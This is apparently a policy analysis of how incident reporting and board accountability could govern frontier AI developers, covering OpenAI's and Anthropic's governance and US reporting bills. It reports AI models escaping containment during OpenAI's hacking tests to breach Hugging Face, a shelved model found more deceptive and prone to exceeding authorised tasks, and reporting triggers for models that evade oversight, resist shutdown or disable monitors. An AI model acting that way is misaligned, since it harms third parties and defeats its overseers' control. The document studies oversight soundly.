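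The AI laws are too new for comparable measurements. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system, plus up to €7,500 for verification. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the estimate does not cover frontier developers' reports or the EU code.

A January 2026 checklist on Mondaq describes the work of complying with SB 53 but doesn't estimate its cost. Its tasks for companies' senior lawyers are to decide what "discover" means, identify covered employees, review every incident report and check the directors' insurance. Even if all this cost $2.33 million a year, like the average section 404 programme in the SEC's survey, that would be less than 0.5% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. It would also be more than twice the maximum fine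 for one violation, so a company that cared only about fines might not pay for it.

The checklist also advises companies to make a single executive responsible for compliance and the accuracy of reports. A law requiring this would add little paperwork for companies that already do it. Most of the additional cost would come from the penalties attached to the role.

Safeguards can cost much more than reporting. OpenAI said that stricter security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A law that requires only incident reports does not directly impose that cost, though reporting an escape may pressure a company to pay it.

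### Can detailed rules keep up with AI?

John Bailey argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The break-even formula shows how such change would make rules more expensive. A rule that becomes obsolete after a year has only that year's cases to justify the cost of writing it, and lawmakers must then pay to write another.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that an AI law passed in 2024 would have been badly out of date by March 2026, because few outsiders in 2024 were worried about autonomous agents. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argues that when a technology's uses are still uncertain, rules can ban useful applications while missing real harms.

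The counterargument is that under a vague duty, someone still has to decide what developers must do. Courts do this one case at a time, and the public lives with the risk in the meantime. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example. Because the case rests on broad standards, the state's lawyers and a judge may have to work out after the breach what OpenAI should have done before it. A ruling could guide later cases much as a rule would, but if the parties settle, the next court may have to start again.

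Bailey's argument is strong against rules that prescribe how to test a model or which safeguards to use, since both may change within months, but it is much weaker against reporting rules. A 72-hour deadline and a requirement to state when the incident happened do not go out of date when developers invent a new kind of model. A trigger such as "a model entered another organisation's systems without permission" should also last for years. Even Cowen's example is open to question, because Senator Wiener believes his 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

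Lawmakers can also make rules easier to revise by putting the details in regulations, as New York's law allows. But developers must then follow another source of law, which may change more often.

### When more detail hides what matters

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, made the best-known case against complicated regulation in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. Calculating a frisbee's flight takes difficult physics, but a dog can catch one by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that bank regulators had chosen the complicated method. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the third, after the financial crisis, was 616.

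The additional detail did not obviously help. Haldane and Madouros compared two measures of the financial strength of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The simple measure divided a bank's capital by its total assets, while the complex one first weighted each asset by its estimated risk. The simple measure better distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived.

This argument supports fewer and simpler rules, but does not particularly support leaving decisions to boards, since a minimum ratio of capital to assets is itself a precise rule. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be a short list of triggers that an engineer can recognise, without a separate category for every kind of model and harm. The comparison is limited because Haldane was trying to predict bank failures from financial data, whereas an official who reads incident reports may be looking for something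 nobody has seen before. But an official with thousands of trivial reports could easily miss the important one.

Duplicate reports add to the volume. Marar (2026) argues in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* that compliance costs accumulate when states set separate rules. Suppose that in 2027 a developer loses control of a publicly available model, someone is seriously hurt, and the investigation takes twelve weeks. The developer would probably owe notices to California, New York and Illinois. If it had signed the EU code, it would also owe the AI Office a first report, at least two updates and a final report, bringing the total to at least seven documents.

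Writing seven documents is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue. The more serious problem is that the work takes time from the few engineers who understand the incident, and they may still be trying to contain it when the first reports are due. One shared form would save much of that time, but only if the authorities also agreed on what counts as an incident.

### Do rules favour incumbents?

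Large companies can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more revenue. In 2006, GAO found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, nearly nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, sees the same danger in OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and committees could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might still be necessary. A year earlier, when OpenAI wanted fewer state requirements, it similarly told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

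The history of Sarbanes-Oxley is a reason for some caution about this claim. Critics blamed the law for a fall in the number of companies listing their shares, especially small ones. But Coates and Srinivasan cite research showing that the fall began before the law passed, and that small listings did not recover after Congress exempted small companies from the auditor's check. High compliance costs can burden small firms without being the main reason they struggle.

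SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds already protect most start-ups. Kimura's argument is stronger against the continuous monitoring that OpenAI proposed, because a company must pay for monitoring whether or not anything goes wrong, while an incident report costs money mainly when there is an incident.

Vague duties can favour incumbents too. A large developer can hire lawyers who know what regulators have accepted as "reasonable steps", or help set that standard through its own practice. A new company may find it cheaper to follow a published list of requirements.

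### What accountability costs inside the boardroom

When directors face personal penalties for not taking reasonable steps but don't know how many steps are enough, their safest course is to commission more reviews and keep more records, some of which protect only the directors. The company may also know much better than the regulator what a safeguard would cost, so it can exaggerate the expense and argue that a reasonable director wouldn't have paid for it. A fixed requirement leaves less room for that argument.

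Unpredictable decisions are a problem even for people who dislike regulation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval for AI models, but says an established approval process would offer due process and some predictability. It finds both lacking in the White House's case-by-case approach.

Fear of liability might also make directors too cautious. After Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies invested less and held more cash than British and Canadian ones, and some researchers blamed the law. Coates and Srinivasan doubt this. A later study compared small American companies on either side of the section 404 threshold and found that investment fell by a similar amount whether or not they had to comply. The decline had also begun by 1999, before the law passed. With incident reporting, cautious directors are more likely to report everything, so that nobody can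 accuse them of hiding anything. Board accountability could then leave officials with too many reports to review, just as a long list of triggers could.

Liability can make directors harder to recruit, or at least more expensive to insure. Median premiums for directors' and officers' insurance rose by more than 150% between 2001 and 2004, according to research that Coates and Srinivasan cite, though the data cover only a small sample of companies incorporated in New York. Independent directors' risk of being sued jumped in 2002 then returned to its earlier level, which suggests that the shock after a new law may pass. AI developers may find such a shock harder to wait out, because they need directors who understand frontier models and don't work for a competitor.

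Regulators need experts who can judge whether an executive acted reasonably, and much of that work will end without a penalty, as it usually has in Britain. An AI authority would have to compete with developers for these experts.

### Who pays

The people who pay for a safeguard often aren't the ones who rely on it. In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) said that companies pay for section 404 and that the cost ultimately falls on employees and active investors. Passive investors, who rarely study individual companies, rely on the protection. In the SEC's 2009 survey, 73% of executives said section 404 had improved their company's controls, but most who compared its costs with its benefits thought the costs were greater. They were judging the benefit to their own companies, which is only part of the benefit to investors.

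Estimates for AI laws are likely to have a similar bias. A developer can add up its legal bills and staff hours and send the total to a legislator. People who may later be harmed by an unreported incident have no costs to report yet, and usually don't know that they have a stake in the law.

| Cost | Who pays at first | Who is likely to bear it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating detailed rules | The legislature or agency | Taxpayers, or large developers where the agency charges them, as in New York |
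| Working out what a vague duty requires | Companies, regulators and courts | Shareholders, customers and taxpayers |
| Checking that reports are accurate | The developer | Shareholders and employees, and customers if prices rise |
| Duplicate reports | The developer and the officials who must match them | Shareholders and taxpayers, and anyone at risk while engineers are busy with forms |
| Insurance and higher pay for directors | The developer | Shareholders |
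| Investigations that end without action | The regulator and the executive under investigation | Whoever funds the regulator, and the executive, whose career may stall |
| Incidents that an outdated rule omits or a board wrongly considers minor | Nobody, until harm occurs | The people harmed, including other companies and their users |

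## Can the boards of AI developers do this job?

Making directors answerable for safety achieves little unless they can find out what their company is doing and stop it. None of the main AI developers has shown that its board can do both. OpenAI has a committee with explicit power to block releases, but it has no known staff and probably depends on managers for most of its information. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but the board's authority over releases is less explicit. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive has enough votes to replace directors who object.

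A board that could answer for safety would need:

- **independence**, meaning directors who don't work for the company, don't profit from a fast release and won't lose their seats for refusing one;
- **expertise**, so that at least some directors can tell whether a test result supports the managers' conclusion;
- **staff** who work for the board, because directors with other jobs can't read thousands of transcripts;
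- **information from outside management**, such as direct contact with employees, auditors and outside investigators;
- **power** to stop a release, including one that managers consider safe.

Directors may lose even a clear legal power the first time they use it. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board fired him over a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. But directors who blocked an important model could face the same opposition from staff and investors.

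### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later built a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation's shares and can appoint and remove all its directors.

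The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities in their states. They let it go ahead in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain, the coalition of advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's second safety framework, counted 20 of them. The coalition opposed the restructuring and still calls it a major loss for the public, so it has a reason to look for failures. California's attorney general was more positive, saying in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI prioritises safety.

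Under one concession, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. If delaying a model would cost $1 billion in sales, the directors may not count the shareholders' loss as a reason to release it. They could still argue for releasing it on the grounds that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

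The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe meetings of the corporation's board.

Stokel-Walker writes that under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The committee does not ordinarily make this decision. It can intervene, but to do so in time it has to know that there is something to question.

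Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its rights or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The agreements specifically mention halting releases, but the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so it is unclear whether a decision to resume a test after a suspicious outage would need the committee's approval.

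### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback.

The two requests show that the committee does more than approve whatever managers propose. But OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests were easy to meet. The public learned of the requests because Musk sued, not because of any reporting duty.

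### Independence, expertise and staff

OpenAI's two boards, which are supposed to check each other, share most of their members. By October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the corporation's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, a website run by critics of the company. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements. Christiano can observe the corporation's board meetings but can't vote.

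Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

The agreements require a majority of the corporation's directors to be independent. OpenAI meets that requirement under a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who works for the company. A stricter definition would also exclude directors whose own companies need OpenAI's goodwill. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

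OpenAI does better on expertise. Kolter and Christiano both have the technical background to question a safety assessment, and neither votes on the corporation's business decisions. But they seem to lack staff to help them. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. The agreements require the corporation to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, under a separate contract that OpenAI has not published.

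OpenAI's nonprofit can afford an oversight office. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. An office costing $10 million a year would take up 1% of that $1 billion. The more likely problem is how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit's role. Taylor testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". But under the 2025 agreements, the nonprofit is also supposed to check whether the corporation ensures safety.

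### Before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs its staff saw between May and July. If no one did, the directors could not have acted on them to stop the tests, and the remedy would be a rule on what staff must escalate. If the directors were told and let the tests continue, OpenAI would need different directors or better advice for the current ones. It seems more likely that they were not told, because by OpenAI's account even its incident-response leaders missed what the agents' message board meant.

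The committee had a clearer role afterwards. Three days after disclosing the breach, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Forlini 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI has not explained what that oversight involved. Kolter and his colleagues may have chosen the questions and interviewed engineers, or only read a draft that managers gave them.

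Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, citing the breach and other incidents. This is weak evidence, because a poor decision to continue a test doesn't show that directors put shareholders first, or even that they made the decision. The coalition has a stronger case on staffing, because the agreements require resources that outsiders can see little sign of.

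The attorneys general of Delaware and California can find out more. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after approving its restructuring. CBS News reported that California had already issued its own. These officials negotiated the committee's powers, so they have reason to ask how the committee used them.

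The public was supposed to learn more from an annual report on the corporation's progress towards its mission, which the agreements also require. The first report was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain when the committee had intervened, how it had learned of incidents, and what staff and funding it had.

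### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows its developer's intentions. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it did not meet the company's standards.

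This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer holding back a finished model on safety grounds, but we don't know who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would normally have been Altman or someone he designated. If managers shelved the model on their own, they showed restraint, but the episode is little evidence of how well the board works. If the committee forced the decision, it can use its power even when a release is weeks away. A regulator assessing OpenAI's board would need to know which happened, and a one-line record of who made the decision would be enough.

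OpenAI also says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In an essay of 30 November, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. It asked for shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

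That request shows that one board can do only so much, because a stronger committee at one company would not remove the fear that a less careful rival will get ahead.

### The dismissed safety staff

The committee needs people who will tell it what managers would rather it didn't hear, so a dispute over three dismissals matters. OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside investigator.

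The two sides disagree about the reason:

| | Account of the dismissals |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The three showed a pattern of misconduct and clearly violated its policies on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. |
| **Korbak** | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. |
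| **Wang** | OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting work and didn't remove it when she asked. |

In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that the dismissals had made current employees "afraid to speak" and worried that OpenAI might use the case to give outside auditors less access.

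Nobody outside OpenAI can check these accounts against the evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But staff saw METR's main technical contact escorted out weeks after METR published its report. If they conclude that talking to outsiders is risky, the committee will depend even more on what managers tell it. The committee could limit the damage by reviewing the dismissals itself and telling staff what it found.

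### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it relies on a trust instead of a nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It owns a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public offering, the seven founders control most of the vote for the other three directors through a company that has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

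The trustees are more clearly independent of Anthropic's profits than most OpenAI directors are of OpenAI's, but their links with the company still matter. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. In August one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid conflict with its managers.

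The trust can also lose its board majority through a vacancy, without any change to the rules. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by 7 October one of the trust's four seats was empty. The trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and under the charter in force before the share offering, Dario Amodei, the chief executive they were supposed to supervise, could break a tie.

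The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees objected to a release, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors with people who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This is a strong threat over months, but it may be too slow to stop a release that is only days away.

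The board itself could act faster, but the filing is unclear about when it must be consulted. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such release decisions to the board. The directors' duty is also looser than at OpenAI, where directors may not count lost sales as a reason to release a model. Anthropic's directors can, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, with no separate rule for safety decisions.

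Anthropic's overseers are experienced, though mostly in other fields. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be very good at questioning managers, but they would need technical staff or outside advisers to judge whether a containment test was sound. The writer Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

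Zvi also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if enough employees side with them. Employees receive special shares to vote on this and a few other matters, and their number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. The vote could protect the company from trustees with bad judgement, but it could also overrule trustees who were right to oppose a popular model, much as OpenAI's staff helped to reverse Altman's dismissal.

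### Companies that founders control

Other developers leave even more power with their founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with theirs. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, hold shares with extra votes, so each can outvote all other shareholders while owning much less than half of his company. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a similar system, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, share control and neither is chief executive.

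The difference becomes clear if most of the directors refuse to release a model and the chief executive wants to overrule them.

| Company | Who can replace most of the directors? | Could the chief executive do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | No, though Altman sits on that board |
| Anthropic | The trust | No. Dario Amodei has one of seven votes in the founders' company, which has no vote on the trust's directors |
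| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | No |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Yes |
| SpaceX | Musk | Yes |

Meta's and SpaceX's directors still owe the usual duties, including the duty of oversight. But a law that punished only ordinary directors would pressure people who can advise the founder but can't stay on the board if he wants them gone. Personal responsibility at these companies would have to fall on the founder to have much effect.

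One safety advantage of founder control is that a founder can delay a model even if investors object, whereas an ordinary chief executive might lose their job for doing so. Anthropic's founders and trust have the same protection. But this protection makes safety depend heavily on the judgement of a few people, which may be better or worse than the market's.

Alphabet's directors have to divide their time between frontier AI and a search engine, an advertising business, a cloud business and much else. Model safety is clearly "mission critical" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, as food safety was for Blue Bell. Alphabet's directors could more easily argue that model safety is one risk among many.

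### What a stock listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing subjects a developer to securities law developed over decades, including some personal liability that no AI statute imposes.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify the company's accounts. Directors can also be personally liable for serious misstatements in the prospectus, the document that offers the shares to investors, unless they can show that they made a reasonable investigation. This is much tougher than Delaware's oversight duty, because directors have to prove that they took care and investors don't have to prove bad faith. Directors could therefore have to pay damages if a prospectus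 wrongly described the developer's containment as reliable.

This liability protects investors, so it covers only what would matter to them. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so an incident that cost it $150 million would reduce its value by 0.01%, and its lawyers could reasonably conclude that investors wouldn't care. Even if the same incident were the first sign of a dangerous new behaviour, securities law would require disclosure only if the behaviour threatened the business, through lost customers, lawsuits or a ban.

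A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to enforce the public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders need at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue its directors for failing to balance the required interests. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's expected valuation, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion, 15,000 times as much. Shareholders could sue over reckless releases, but they could equally claim that excessive caution had neglected their financial interests. People harmed by a model can't bring such a suit unless they own shares.

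Anthropic warns in its filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even if this hurts the near-term value of its shares, NDTV Profit reports. An investor who has read that warning can't easily claim to have been misled if Anthropic releases a model late out of caution.

Shareholders can put pressure on a company without winning a vote. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock. Anthropic also owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of these contracts. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June,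 so it could afford to hold back one model for several months. A longer pause would be harder, and its directors would know that when deciding whether to hold a model back.

OpenAI's directors would face similar pressure after a listing, even though they are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its power to appoint and remove directors, and that the committee will keep its contractual rights. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its charter in ways that weaken the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to reduce its special voting rights.

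## Which approach suits mandatory incident reporting?

Detailed rules suit the parts of incident reporting that outsiders can check, such as what triggers a report, when it is due, what it must contain and which records the company keeps. Making a director or executive responsible can do more than rules for the parts that depend on decisions inside the company, especially finding out why an incident happened and fixing the cause. The main proposals in Congress would set rules but give boards almost no role.

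### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It borrows California's four triggers but drops the requirement of death or bodily injury from two of them. A developer would have to report:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them;
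- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, under the same conditions as in California.

The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A company couldn't wait until it was certain, but the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI in May, an internal team had the facts, but the company's leaders did not understand them.

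Every frontier developer would owe incident reports, while other duties depend on the company's size over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports, and a public report on each new model |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
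| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately. In the earlier example, California would have to prove 56 separate violations to deter silence, while 56 days of silence would be enough under the FRONTIER Act.

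The bill requires much less in the report itself. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and say whether it involved internal use of a model. Regulations may add other fields, but the bill doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or say what it has fixed. The bill bans knowingly inaccurate statements in the public reports on new models but not in incident reports, although lying to a federal agency is generally already a crime.

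A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review each report, but could not subpoena logs or question staff. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment, the closest thing to an investigation, but only of very large developers. A smaller company could fill in three fields and receive no follow-up.

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California. A licensed verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill sets no similar duty to pass on an alarming incident report.

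The requirements barely mention directors. The yearly audit must assess whether the developer has made senior staff responsible for its safety framework and given them enough power to carry it out. Auditors and verifiers must sign their reports, but nobody at the developer has to sign an incident report.

The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, and an employee could do the same, but the bill does not protect employees whose bosses find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", which would matter more as the number of reports grew.

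The bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, which in August listed the bill's last action as referral to committee. If the bill passed, one federal form could replace several state ones, but if the federal office worked badly, the states could not easily make up for it.

### Representative Moran's alternative

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give companies seven days to report instead of three, but would require more information. Companies would have to describe the event, when they discovered it, and any known cause or failed safeguard, then send further reports as they learn more. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers, based on their capabilities or other thresholds.

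The triggers are much wider than those in the FRONTIER Act. They include a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown, and an attempt to steal weights if it had a credible chance of success. Some don't require an event. A developer that found its model could materially speed up weapons development would have to report the capability, even if nobody had misused it.

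Moran also defines near misses unusually. A company must report a serious event that was reasonably likely to happen and was avoided only through luck or someone else's actions. If the company's own safeguard stopped the event, no report is due under that clause. This limits the number of reports and gives companies a reason to build safeguards that work, but officials would not learn which safeguards had worked.

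The bill would let the Commerce Department subpoena witnesses and records and fine a company up to $2 million a day. Those powers are for enforcing the reporting duty. Officials could use them to find out whether a company had hidden a model's escape, but the bill doesn't set up an inquiry into why the model escaped. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

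Other bills are narrower. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme for collecting reports of AI flaws. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### The October guidance and the White House process

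The most detailed federal text is a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on 16 October 2026. The practices cover control incidents, in which an agent compromises its operator's controls without instruction, and control near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

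The guidance is strongest on what companies should do between an incident and a report, where both bills are weak. Under the guidance, companies should keep the model's weights, earlier saved versions, network logs and records of the actions their controls blocked. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders should allow a run to start or resume only if they are satisfied that the risk is acceptable. A rule like that would have made a named person at OpenAI responsible for the decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July.

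After meeting their legal duties, companies are asked to share control incidents and near misses with units at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. If courts and regulators use them that way, the practices would make a vague board duty somewhat more specific without any new law. The article also suggests having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to keep them legally privileged. This is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most useful findings out of the shared reports.

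The White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents to federal officials, Hoefer writes. The group has called reporting a national security duty, but it named no way of monitoring compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Its recommendations are due 120 days after 4 October, on 1 February 2027. Mandatory reporting is under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

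The group's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested something closer to a combination of the two. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he describes independent auditors reporting to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce. Directors would get information that managers hadn't filtered. But if auditors report only to the board, officials still need a way to know when to start checking.

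### Triggers and deadlines

The trigger for reporting should mostly be a rule, because the first person to apply it is usually an engineer on call rather than a director. Deciding what it should cover is harder. The first two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September brief are to cover near misses and to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach supports both recommendations.

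The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. Its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recommends tying mandatory reporting to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. It argues that broad definitions make important reports hard to find among the rest, and that vague ones lead each company to report different things. The Forum's members would benefit from a narrow duty, but it is right about vague definitions.

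Voluntary sharing has a poor record on escapes, though. The Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The agreement may have worked well for other threats, and the Forum says it led to concrete improvements, but companies couldn't share incidents they hadn't looked for.

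A reasonable compromise is to require developers to report a few near misses, defined by facts an engineer can see: a model reached an outside system, copied its weights or switched off a monitor. Reporting other near misses could remain voluntary. The board would also have a general duty to report serious events that the list doesn't cover. Because no list will anticipate everything, this is the one part of the reporting trigger where holding a director responsible works better than a detailed rule.

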